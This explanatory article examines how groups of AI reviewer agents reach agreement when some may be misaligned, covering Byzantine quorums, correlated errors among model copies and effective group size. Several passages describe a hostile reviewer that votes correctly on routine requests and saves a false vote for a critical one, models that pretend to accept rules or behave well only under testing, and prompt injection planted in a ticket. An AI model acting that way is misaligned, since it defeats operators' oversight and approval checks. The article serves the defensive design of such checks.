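# Reaching agreement among AI agents when some may not share their operators' goals

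## What it means for a group of AI agents to agree

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps on someone's behalf, calling tools or exchanging messages. Researchers often require somewhat more. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, 2026), a survey of one family of such systems, lists reasoning, planning, memory and tool use. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and whose intentions it should serve. When an operator lets several agents settle a question together, each agent that has a vote or a part in the procedure counts as one member of the group. Members may run on different models, or they may be copies, which are separate running instances of the same model weights, whatever role or instructions each instance has.

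*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) traces the question of how unreliable parts can reach a common decision to Pease, Shostak and Lamport, who in 1980 studied how computers can settle on one value when some of them send false information. Most of the vocabulary below comes from that research. Language models add a difficulty, because their operators ask them for judgement. A computer in a replicated database can check mechanically whether a command is well formed, but an agent that reviews a security request must judge whether the request is safe, and it can follow every rule of the procedure and still be wrong.

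### Committees and pipelines

In a committee, agents judge the same question in parallel and a rule combines their answers. The rule may be a simple threshold. For example, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) sets majority consensus at 50% of the agents, supermajority at 66% and unanimity at all of them. In a pipeline, agents work in sequence, each on the output of the one before. Many real systems mix the two by placing a small committee of checkers at one stage of a pipeline.

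Operators use such groups partly to catch errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust in eleven days. In the trial run, one agent wrote the new version of each file, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. All of them were copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, and Sumner works at Anthropic. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writing agent's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. They found one fault that would have released the same piece of memory twice, in code that had compiled without errors.

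Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports results from a similar arrangement. Several agents search each proposed change to the company's code in parallel and then verify their findings, and a human still decides whether to approve the change. The share of changes that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. This figure comes from the tool's vendor, and more comments do not necessarily mean fewer bugs, though engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

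Another reason to use several agents is to divide work. In Anthropic's 2025 Research system, a lead agent gives parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel, which suits material too large for one model to process at once. Such a group may need to agree on very little.

An operator may also require agreement so that no single agent holds a dangerous power. If several agents must approve a change before it takes effect, one agent that an attacker has taken over cannot make the change alone. This is the most demanding use of agreement, because the operator has to assume from the start that some agent in the group may be working against them.

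### Seven reviewers and one request

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), a theoretical paper on this last use, opens with a request to widen the access of an operator's deployment account, which software uses to install new versions of a program. So far the account can only inspect the production system, the live system customers depend on. The request would give it write access, which would let it change that system.

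Suppose seven agents review the request, and each receives the same text, system description, evidence and policy. Under the policy's isolation rule, a deployment account must have no power over the part of the system that controls the rest. Write access would break that rule, so the correct decision is to refuse. In He and Yu's scenario, every reviewer proves its identity, answers in time, votes once and signs what it should. The group still approves the request, and nothing in the record of the vote looks wrong.

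### Agreement, validity and liveness

Agreement means that no two correctly behaving members settle on different decisions. Validity means that the decision meets some stated condition. Liveness means that the group eventually reaches a decision; the older literature usually calls this termination. *Time-Free and Timer-Based Assumptions Can Be Combined to Solve Authenticated Byzantine Consensus* (2015) explains that the definitions apply only to correctly behaving members because a faulty member can decide anything, and may even propose different values to different members, so no single value counts as its proposal.

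A group can have any two of these properties and lack the third. For example, seven reviewers whose software returns "approve" for every request always answer, and always answer alike, so agreement and liveness hold, but they also approve the breach. In *On the Validity of Consensus*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of example, in which every member decides a predetermined value, to explain why a definition of consensus needs a validity condition.

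Now suppose all seven reviewers must concur before anything counts as decided, and one of them crashes. No member decides, so liveness fails. Agreement and validity still hold, because no two members decide differently and none decides wrongly.

Agreement can fail alone only if a question has more than one acceptable answer. Suppose the reviewers must replace the bad request with a safe one, and they could either leave the account as it is or give it write access to a separate test system. If each reviewer acts on its own preference, four may carry out the first option and three the second. Every reviewer has made a decision that the isolation rule permits, but the account now has two conflicting sets of permissions. He and Yu's model allows such cases, since several changes may be valid in the same circumstances. If a question has only one correct answer and validity means finding it, reviewers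 who make valid decisions also agree.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports an experiment that separates failing to decide from deciding badly. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents each started with random numbers between 0 and 50 and had up to fifty rounds of messages to converge on one of those starting numbers. Nothing in the game favoured one number over another. With no hostile member present, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus, and most of the failures were timeouts, a loss of liveness. This shows that agents can fail to reach agreement even when they have no reason to prefer different outcomes. The overall success rate is probably a poor guide to the strongest current models, because the agents ran on two small models and the larger succeeded far more often (67.4% against 15.8%).

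Validity in that game was a formal condition requiring the number to be one that an honest agent started with. Such conditions vary in strength. Weak validity requires that if every member is correct and all propose the same value, the group must decide that value. Strong validity requires this whenever all the correct members propose the same value, whatever the faulty ones propose. The non-triviality condition in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) is looser than either, since a group could meet it while deciding the opposite of what all its members had proposed.

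A group can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong. If all the correctly behaving reviewers overlook the breach and propose approval, strong validity *requires* the group to approve. External validity comes closer to ensuring correctness, because it requires the decided value to pass a test that the application supplies. If a program can run that test, this may be enough. He and Yu consider tests that no program can run with modest computing resources, so the reviewers' judgement stands in for the test. They distinguish a certificate's formal validity, which means that enough distinct members signed the same request, from its semantic validity, which means that it is correct.

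Votes alone cannot guarantee that a group's decision is correct. Any record of votes that the group's rule accepts could result from reviewers judging a safe request well or an unsafe one badly. Because the rule depends only on the record, it accepts the request in both cases. A guarantee of correctness therefore needs something besides the votes, such as a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many reviewers will endorse the same unsafe request.

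### Diverging goals and honest error

A member's goal can differ from its operator's intention because someone has tampered with the member. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker who can add text to a document that a reviewer reads, such as the ticket that accompanies the access request, inserts an instruction to approve. An attacker might instead steal the reviewer's credentials and vote in its place. The underlying model may be sound in both cases.

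Training can give a model an unwanted goal. Developers reward the behaviour they can score, and the resulting disposition may match their purpose on the training tasks but not elsewhere. Even without tampering, a reviewer with a lasting tendency to favour wide permissions for AI agents would approve the request. Other copies of the model would have the same tendency, because it is in the weights.

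An agent may also acquire a goal only during the task. A reviewer agent could begin with the operator's aim, exchange a few dozen messages with the agent that needs access, and end up treating the deployment's success as its own objective. Inspecting the reviewer's weights or original instructions might reveal nothing wrong, so an investigator would need to read the messages.

An agent may also pursue the role its operator assigned too narrowly. Sumner writes that the Claude that wrote the code "wants the code to get accepted", much as a human author would, so he kept authors and reviewers separate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for a separate approving agent, because an agent assigned to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Reviewers can have the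 same problem. A reviewer told to clear the queue will tend to approve, and one told only to find faults may block sound requests.

In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is arbitrary behaviour by a member of a group, whatever the motive. This includes lying, colluding and telling different members different things. A member that knowingly casts a false vote commits a Byzantine fault even if every message it sends is correctly formed.

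A reviewer can also share the operator's goal and still make an honest error, because it misreads the isolation rule or relies on an outdated diagram of the system. This is what He and Yu call an epistemic fault, a wrong judgement by a member that follows every rule of the protocol. A mistaken approval and a malicious one are the same signed message, so a single vote cannot show which kind of fault caused it. Better evidence or a clearer rule should correct many mistaken reviewers but will do little about one that is pursuing a different goal. A hostile reviewer, unlike a mistaken one, can also choose when to vote wrongly. It can vote correctly on a thousand routine requests and save its false vote for the request that matters, so a good track record is much stronger evidence against error than against hostility.

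Honest errors can let the breach pass if the mistaken reviewers all endorse it. If their errors differ, with one abstaining, another timing out and a third rejecting a sound request, a good proposal may never gather enough support, and the group loses liveness.

### N, f and q

N is the number of members, f is the largest number of Byzantine members the group must withstand, and q is the quorum threshold, the number of endorsements a decision needs to take effect. For the seven reviewers, N = 7, f = 2 and q = 5. Under the classical limit, fewer than a third of members may be Byzantine, so a group of seven can withstand at most two. He and Yu's conditions then leave five as the only workable threshold, even if nobody makes an honest mistake.

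The value of f is an assumption the operator makes when designing the group. The operator cannot determine from the votes how many members are Byzantine, and the true number may be lower or higher than f. If only four reviewers approve a request, the account stays unchanged, but He and Yu's procedure does not treat the missing quorum as a finding that the request was invalid; some reviewers may have failed to answer.

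### Independence

Requiring five endorsements protects the operator from honest error only to the extent that the reviewers err independently. Two fair coins tossed separately both show heads a quarter of the time, because ½ × ½ = ¼. If the coins are glued together with the same face up and tossed as a pair, both show heads half the time, and seeing the second coin adds no information once the first has been seen. Each coin still shows heads half the time, so someone who studied only one of them would not notice the change.

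Two events are independent when the chance of both happening equals the product of their separate chances, as with the coins tossed separately. Learning that one has happened then doesn't change the chance of the other. For reviewers, the relevant events are errors. Two competent reviewers will give the same answer to most clear requests, but that alone doesn't make their errors dependent. Their errors are dependent if one reviewer is more likely to misjudge a request when the other misjudges it.

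In a group of seven reviewers, correlated errors greatly increase the risk of approving a breach. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of overlooking the breach and none is Byzantine. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more overlook it is about 0.018%, or one in 5,700. If the seven are glued, meaning they all make the same errors, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single reviewer. If two members are Byzantine and always approve, the breach gets through when three of the other five overlook it. This happens in about one in 117 such requests if the five err independently, and one in ten if they are glued. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and sharing weights, training data, prompts or sources makes their errors more correlated.

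## Stating which faults the group must survive

The limit of two Byzantine members among seven comes from research on computers. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that a group can withstand f Byzantine members only if it has at least 3f + 1 members. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about generals who besiege a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, and the loyal ones must still agree on one plan. The name "Byzantine fault" comes from this story.

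### Three members and one traitor

Lamport writes in a note on the first paper that, before 1980, people generally assumed three computers could tolerate one faulty one because the other two would outvote it. Outvoting works if the faulty computer gives every member the same wrong answer, but it can fail if the faulty computer gives them different answers.

Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 must attack, because loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander. He must therefore attack whenever the commander tells him to. By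 the same reasoning, a loyal lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, and Pease and colleagues proved that no number of further messages would help.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let six members withstand two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the members. One traitor among the three would control only two members, so the procedure would still work, and the three generals could reach agreement despite the traitor. That is impossible, so six members are too few to withstand two traitors.

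A group of four can reach agreement despite one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received, and each takes the majority of the three reports he then holds. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two correct reports and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result. The loyal members may never learn who the traitor was. Withstanding f traitors takes f + 1 rounds of such messages. Seven members with two traitors therefore need three rounds, and the last round alone takes 120 messages to pass on one member's value.

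### Why the seven reviewers need five endorsements

When a group decides by collecting signed endorsements, the same limit follows from counting the members that two quorums share. He and Yu make this argument about groups of AI reviewers.

Any two quorums, each of q members, have at least 2q − N members in common, because there are only N members to fill 2q places. To rule out two conflicting decisions, the common part must include at least one member that isn't Byzantine, since that member will sign only one of them. The overlap must therefore be larger than f:

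2q − N > f

The group must also be able to decide when all f Byzantine members stay silent, so q can be at most N − f. Substituting q = N − f into the inequality gives 2(N − f) − N > f, which simplifies to N > 3f, or N ≥ 3f + 1 in whole numbers.

With N = 7 and f = 2, q can be at most five, because two silent reviewers could block every decision if six endorsements were required. Any two groups of five share at least three reviewers, and at most two of those can be Byzantine. If four endorsements were enough, two groups of four might share only one reviewer, who could sign two conflicting permission changes if Byzantine. A group of six reviewers has no workable threshold, because q could be at most four and two groups of four might share only the two Byzantine members.

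The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists for a large enough group, but not that agents will find one by themselves. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked a group well within the limit, with fifteen honest agents and two Byzantine ones, to agree on a whole number. In repeated sets of ten runs, the number that ended in agreement ranged from none to eight. When software removed the most extreme proposals before the honest agents chose their next number, all ten runs succeeded. The agents ran on a small model, and the Byzantine ones pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes proposals. Even so, an operator who relies on N ≥ 3f + 1 should let ordinary software carry out the protocol.

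### Timing, identity and signatures

The 1982 proofs assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a member can tell when an expected message is missing. To notice a missing message, members need a maximum delivery time and clocks that roughly agree. Lamport and colleagues report that without such clocks, or something equivalent, no procedure works, even against traitors who only stay silent.

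Language models fit this assumption badly. A reviewer may answer in a second or spend much longer reading evidence, and under a strict deadline a slow but honest reviewer counts as faulty. He and Yu therefore assume only that delays eventually become bounded. Under their rule, a late message can delay a decision but cannot produce two conflicting decisions.

Signatures change the limit because they stop a traitor from misreporting what somebody else said. In the three-member story, a treacherous commander who sent conflicting orders would have to sign both "attack" and "retreat". The lieutenants could show each other the signed orders, see the contradiction, and fall back on the same default. Pease and colleagues showed that, with unforgeable signatures, members can reach a consistent view of everyone's values no matter how many members are faulty. Lamport's note gives a stricter requirement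 of 2f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. This probably applies when the members then take a majority vote on those values, because the honest members have to outnumber the traitors.

He and Yu's reviewers sign everything, but the design still needs 3f + 1 reviewers to tolerate f Byzantine ones. A Byzantine reviewer can sign two conflicting votes with its valid key, and because messages may be late, the others can't always wait to compare what everyone signed before they act. Lamport and colleagues also warn that anyone who has seen a signature can copy it. An approval of a harmless request could therefore be reused for a dangerous one unless the signature covers something unique to the request. In He and Yu's design, each signature covers the request and the evidence the reviewer was given.

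### Groups with missing channels

So far, every member could send messages directly to every other. If some channels are missing, members have to relay messages, and a traitor along the route can alter or drop them. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that unanimity is then possible only if the faulty members number less than a third of the group and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal can cut the rest off from one another. A course text from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics states the second condition as a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, where f is the number of faulty members. A message can then travel by 2f + 1 separate routes, at most f of which pass through a traitor, so most copies arrive intact.

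For the seven reviewers this means a connectivity of five, so each needs a direct channel to at least five of the other six. These figures apply to two-way channels; one-way channels need a stronger condition.

A common arrangement for AI agents, in which a lead agent relays everything between its subagents, fails this test. Removing the lead cuts the subagents off from each other, so the connectivity is one and the group can't withstand even one Byzantine member. Signatures would stop the lead from altering what a subagent said, but it could still withhold the message. Lamport and colleagues' method for signed messages requires only that the loyal members can reach each other through other loyal members, but a hostile lead agent breaks that condition too.

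### Outvoting a misaligned model

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose using these results against AI systems that may have the wrong goals. They start from the difficulty of making any one model safe. Attackers find ways around the refusals that developers build into a model, mathematical verification doesn't scale to large models, and a model may only pretend to accept the rules its developer imposes. They argue that an operator should accept that any single model may fail and make sure that no single model can decide anything important.

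Under this proposal, the operator gives the same input to 3f + 1 models, isolates them so that each can influence the outcome only through its vote, and acts only when a quorum votes for the same output. A deceptive model counts as a Byzantine member, and the sound models outvote it. The precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers ran in step and voted out any that disagreed.

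This approach is attractive because the operator needs only a justified limit on how many models are misaligned, and doesn't have to discover which ones or why. That requirement is much easier to meet than proving that a particular model is trustworthy. The approach also covers the most difficult case, a misaligned model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it.

In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a car's five decision modules judge that an object in the road is a plastic bag, one judges that it is a person, and the car drives on. They count this as a success because they stipulate that the object is a bag, but with the same vote the car would also drive on if the object were a person.

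deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge most of this. They write that the guarantee is void if one flaw can affect more than f modules, and that modules which share a flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". The Shuttle's four main computers ran identical software, so its designers added a fifth computer with separately written software. For the same reason deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs, training data and vendors, and they present voting as an addition to alignment work rather than a replacement for it. The paper describes an architecture and reports no experiments. Its argument is sound against a misaligned minority, but it gives an operator no way to establish that the misaligned models *are* a minority.

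### How an honest quorum approves a breach

The classical theory assumes that every member outside the Byzantine set follows the protocol and handles each command correctly. This is reasonable for replicated computers. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting relies on all the nonfaulty processors producing the same output, which they do as long as they receive the same input.

The generals face a harder question because they have to judge which plan is better. Lamport and colleagues require that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they deliberately leave "bad" undefined. They reason that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan could be called bad. In effect, the loyal generals' opinion is the standard for a good plan, even if most of them have misread the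 enemy's strength.

He and Yu's objection concerns the honest quorum problem, which arises when so many members commit the same epistemic fault that together they approve an invalid request. "Honest" here means only that the members obey the protocol.

Their proof that agreement doesn't imply correctness uses a precise version of the seven-reviewer scenario. None of the reviewers is Byzantine, but five endorse the request by mistake and two abstain. The five endorsements form a valid certificate, so any consensus protocol that accepts such certificates will approve the request, and every member will record the same decision. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often it will.

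The proof that votes alone cannot guarantee correctness covers every rule that looks only at who voted and how, including unanimity and weighted voting. Any useful rule must approve a request for at least one record of votes. He and Yu take such a record and describe two situations that fit it. Suppose the diagram given to the reviewers shows no connection between the production system and the part that controls everything else. If there is no connection, write access is safe, but if the diagram left one out, write access breaks the isolation rule. The reviewers have the same evidence and cast the same votes in both situations, so the rule approves the request in both.

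So far this shows only that the rule *could* approve an unsafe request. To complete the proof, He and Yu choose a pattern of errors in which the reviewers produce this record every time the unsafe situation arises. This pattern is allowed if nothing restricts how honest reviewers err, and it makes the rule certain to approve the unsafe request.

No real group of reviewers errs every time, and the theorem doesn't imply that one does. But a limit on the reviewers' errors is an additional fact about them that the operator can't infer from the votes.

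He and Yu also prove that adding copies of a model can't reduce the risk below a certain floor. If a hidden common cause can make every copy endorse the same unsafe request, and there are enough copies to form a quorum by themselves, the chance of an unsafe approval is at least the chance of that common cause. If that chance is 10%, as for the glued reviewers, seventy copies are no safer than seven as long as the copies can still meet the threshold alone.

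### What the operator has to add

An outside verifier is the strongest addition to the votes. For the access request, this could be a program that works out which parts of the system the account could change and checks them against the isolation rule. If such a program exists and covers the whole rule, the reviewers' votes add little on whether the request breaks it.

Independent evidence can also rule out the unsafe situation. An accurate record from the running system would show whether the missing connection exists. Giving the reviewers more documents may not help, because seven reviewers who all read the same outdated diagram share its error. Lamport and colleagues similarly note that their procedure can ensure that every computer uses the same reading from a faulty sensor, but the reading may still be meaningless.

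If neither is available, the operator can measure how many honest members are likely to endorse the same invalid request and set the threshold above that number plus f. With q = 5 and f = 2, the group is safe as long as no more than two honest members endorse the same invalid request. This bound holds only with a stated probability and only for the kind of request the operator measured, so an attacker who can choose the request will look for a different kind.

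The paper is a preprint from July 2026. Both authors belong to OpenKedge, a project that develops approval systems for AI agents, and the paper presents its theory as a foundation for two of them, Semantic Quorum Assurance and the Sovereign Assurance Boundary. The affiliation matters little for the impossibility proofs, which are short enough for a reader to check, but more for the suggestion that measured bounds can make such groups dependable, because the paper's only worked figures come from an invented example.

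### Which faults count towards f

An operator must decide which failures count towards f and which count as honest errors. In their classification, He and Yu separate Byzantine faults from crashes, in which a member stops, and from epistemic faults. They call epistemic faults coherent if several members endorse the same invalid request, and dispersive if members make different errors that only prevent a sound request from getting enough support.

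A mistaken member still signs only one of two conflicting decisions, so it can't break agreement, and the overlap calculation can ignore it. An operator may count mistaken members as Byzantine anyway, but the group must then be larger. It would need ten members instead of seven to allow for two Byzantine reviewers and one honest reviewer who wrongly endorses a request.

Some of the four sources of diverging goals fit these classes better than others. The clearest case is tampering in which an attacker steals a reviewer's credentials and can then sign anything, which is a Byzantine fault. Prompt injection is harder to classify because the reviewer may still follow the protocol while the inserted text controls its judgement. He and Yu allow the operator either to raise f to include the reviewers an attacker might influence or to use a worst-case bound on those reviewers' false endorsements.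 If all seven reviewers read the poisoned ticket and all seven are susceptible, the group fails under either approach.

An agent that pursues its role too narrowly usually produces epistemic faults. These are coherent among reviewers who are all told to clear the queue and dispersive among reviewers told only to find problems. deVadoss and Artzt would probably call both kinds Byzantine, since they treat a departure from the operator's values as a Byzantine fault. Calling them epistemic is more useful here because the operator wrote the instruction and can change it. That label is no longer adequate if a reviewer starts misreporting evidence to get its way.

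A goal that an agent acquires during the task is harder to classify, because the agent may start out honest and become hostile before it votes. He and Yu's basic theorems assume that the set of Byzantine members is fixed throughout. If the agent knowingly votes against its operator's interests, f has to cover every member that might turn hostile before the decision. If a long exchange has only distorted the agent's judgement, the fault is epistemic.

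The most serious dispute concerns goals that come from training. DeVadoss and Artzt treat a misaligned model as a Byzantine member. Under He and Yu's definitions, a reviewer that sincerely favours wide permissions and follows the protocol has an epistemic fault, which is coherent if its copies share the tendency. The Byzantine label is safer if the model might understand that its vote is false, because a measured error rate gives little protection against a member that can choose when to vote falsely. But an operator who uses that label must apply it to every member with the same weights. If seven reviewers are copies of one such model, f is seven, and no threshold can protect the operator.

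## When copies of one model count as separate members

An operator who needs seven reviewers can start seven copies of one model within minutes. How many separate members they count as depends on which fault the operator fears. Seven copies on seven machines count as close to seven members if the fault is a crash, but close to one if the fault is that the model misunderstands the isolation rule.

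### Faults that copies share

Copies on separate machines crash almost independently, because a machine that loses power stops only the copies running on it. They can still fail together if the machines depend on something in common. An outage at the company that serves the model stops every copy at once, and He and Yu list provider infrastructure among the things reviewers may share, along with weights, prompts, sources and tools. Similarly, stolen credentials affect every copy that shares them. If each reviewer has its own key and the operator stores the keys separately, a thief who takes one key controls only one vote, even though all seven reviewers run on the same weights.

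Copies also vary independently at random. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and software usually picks each one at random according to probabilities that the model computes. Two copies with identical instructions can therefore reach different answers. If a model misreads a diagram in one attempt out of ten, most of the seven copies will read it correctly and outvote any that don't.

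Other faults affect all the copies together. If the model never learned that one permission implies another, every copy has that gap. A misleading instruction or an outdated diagram affects every copy that reads it, and a goal that comes from training is in every copy's weights. A poisoned ticket that nearly always misleads the model will mislead nearly all of its copies. Retraining differs from copying in this respect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points fall for partly different hostile inputs.

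A goal that an agent acquires during a task is a mixed case. It exists only in that agent's conversation, so a fresh copy doesn't have it, though copies that exchange messages can pass it on.

### Independent samples with a shared error

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much of a model's error is random variation and how much all its copies share. They used Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models. The agents worked in teams of 2 to 30 copies of one model and answered before exchanging any messages. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1.

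The study divides the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

The first part, μ, is the model's average error over all questions. The second, c, is its further average error on this question. The third, u, is the remaining error in a single answer. All copies have the same μ and c, so averaging their answers can shrink only u. Suppose a model's typical estimate for the coffee is a hundred times too high, and single answers range from fifty to two hundred times too high. The average of thirty copies will be close to a hundred times too high.

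After the researchers subtracted the average for the question and the run, the leftover errors of two teammates were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. But the full errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 across questions, because both contain the shared component c.

These two findings are compatible because the copies' answers are independent only to someone who already knows how the model usually does on a question. Without that knowledge, the first copy's error predicts most of the second's. This is the case for an operator with a new access request, since nobody yet knows whether the model usually gets that request wrong.

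Using thirty copies instead of one reduced error by only 1.7% for the median model and 5.4% at best. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Answers from different models were less correlated than answers from copies of the same model, but at 0.591 they were still far from independent.

The correlations alone don't show whether the models learned the same wrong facts from similar texts, the questions were misleading, or the answer key was wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in the key for 5.5% of the questions, but excluding those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which accounts for about 17% of the question-level error in the median model.

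Most attempts to remove the shared part failed. When the copies read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread within a team fell by 93%, but the question-level error hardly changed. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than those models' own single-model teams, but no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. The researchers also used questions with known answers to fit a correction. It removed the overall bias μ but not c, and reduced a single agent's error by 2.7% in the median model.

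The fifteen models were small by 2026 standards, with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eleven under 15 billion, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning. A strong reasoning model may well share less of its error between attempts. The amount of shared error also varies with the task. In a small set of questions about how many objects fit in a container, the same-model correlation was 0.733, and one model reduced its error by 21.7% through averaging. The study supports the distinction between shared and separate error better than it supports any particular number for a group of security reviewers.

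### Effective size

A correlation can be converted into a number of members. Suppose each of N reviewers gets a score of 1 for a wrong judgement and 0 for a right one. Each score has variance σ², and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of the share of reviewers who are wrong has N terms for the individual reviewers and N(N − 1) terms for the pairs:

(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

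For M independent reviewers the same variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective size, the number of independent members whose vote would vary as much as that of the actual group:

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective size is N when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. Seven copies with ρ = 0.5 have an effective size of 7 / (1 + 3) = 1.75. As N grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 it never exceeds 2, and even seventy copies have an effective size of only 1.97. With the same-model correlation in the Fermi study, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.10 independent agents, while thirty agents with the cross-model correlation would be equivalent to 1.65.

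The same reasoning works for a choice between approving and refusing. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give a formula for the correlation between copies that answer separately. If a copy errs on request k with probability p, and p̄ is the average of p over all requests, then

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

The correlation thus measures how unevenly a model's errors are spread over the requests. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of wrongly endorsing each request in one-fifth of the unsafe requests and never endorses the rest, so it errs 10% of the time. The variance of p is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04, so ρ is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, and seven copies have an effective size of 1.9.

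### The chance that a whole quorum fails

The operator can't work out from an effective size of 1.9 how often at least five of the seven reviewers will endorse the same unsafe request. In the group just described, this happens on 4.5% of unsafe requests, because on a fifth of them each copy's verdict is effectively a separate coin toss, and five or more copies then endorse the request 22.7% of the time. When errors were independent at the same individual rate, the figure was 0.018%.

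Seven reviewers could also err in a different pattern. On 17.5% of unsafe requests, exactly four of them, chosen at random, endorse the request, and on the rest none do. Each reviewer still errs 10% of the time, the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is still 0.44, and the effective size is still 1.9. But five reviewers never err together, so a threshold of five endorsements stops every unsafe request.

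The example is idealized, but it shows that two groups can have the same effective size and very different chances of total failure. Effective size depends on pairs of members, whereas a quorum fails when many members err at once. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine different models had an effective size of 2.18, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole set would have been less than one.

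The effective size also depends on which errors one counts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives the same 32 judges an effective size of about 2 when it counts right and wrong answers, and up to 3.75 when it compares the panel's distribution of answers with human annotators'. An operator setting a threshold should therefore count in tests how many reviewers endorse the same bad request, especially in the worst cases, and use the effective size as a warning that the nominal N is too high.

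### A floor that more copies cannot lower

The minimum risk that a common cause sets for a group of copies follows from a short calculation. Let c be the probability that the cause is present and makes every copy endorse a bad action, and let r be the probability that the copies approve the action through separate errors when it is absent. The total risk is

c + (1 − c)r

which is at least c. More copies or a better threshold can reduce r, but neither affects c.

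A cause of error that all the copies share can account for most of the risk even if it is rare. Suppose each of the seven reviewers again overlooks a breach 10% of the time, but two of those ten percentage points come from one misconception that all the copies have, and the other errors are independent. Five or more reviewers then overlook the breach about 2.0% of the time, or once in fifty, compared with once in 5,700 if all errors were independent. The misconception causes a fifth of each reviewer's errors and nearly all of the group's. The group's effective size of 3.3 makes it look safer than it is. Increasing the group to seventy copies and the threshold to fifty leaves the risk at 2.0%.

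The floor assumes that the common cause is strong enough to sway every copy. When it is weaker, the effect of adding copies depends on how many must agree. Suppose a confusing request leads each copy to endorse it with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. If five-sevenths of the group must agree, seven copies approve the request 42% of the time, but seventy copies do so only about 3% of the time. With a simple majority, extra copies make the result worse, since seven copies approve the request 71% of the time and seventy-one copies about 96% of the time.

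In their work on scaling, Fortuna and Bertalanič state the general rule that as the number of copies grows, a plurality vote converges on the answer the model gives most often to a question. More copies therefore help when that answer is right but entrench the error when it is wrong. They tested this on 13 small models in teams of up to 30. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of thirty was right 54.4% of the time. Voting achieved almost none of this possible gain, because the correct answers were in the minority. Most of these models had to give an answer before explaining it, which probably made their arithmetic worse.

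Copies are therefore more useful for finding a fault than for voting on whether one exists. If one of the seven reviewers notices that the diagram omits a connection, and a program can confirm that the connection exists, the other six votes don't matter. Even without such a program, an operator may be able to recover a correct minority answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model to compare the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverged. This model found the right answer in 65% of the school mathematics problems where a wrong majority had outvoted a right minority. Yang and colleagues attribute such wrong majorities to shared training data, shared preferences from alignment training and cues in the prompt, though they didn't measure these causes separately.

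### Temperature, prompts, roles and fine-tuning

Operators often try to make copies differ. The easiest way is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model chooses less likely words. This increases random variation but does not change the model's knowledge. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread of the estimates more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most.

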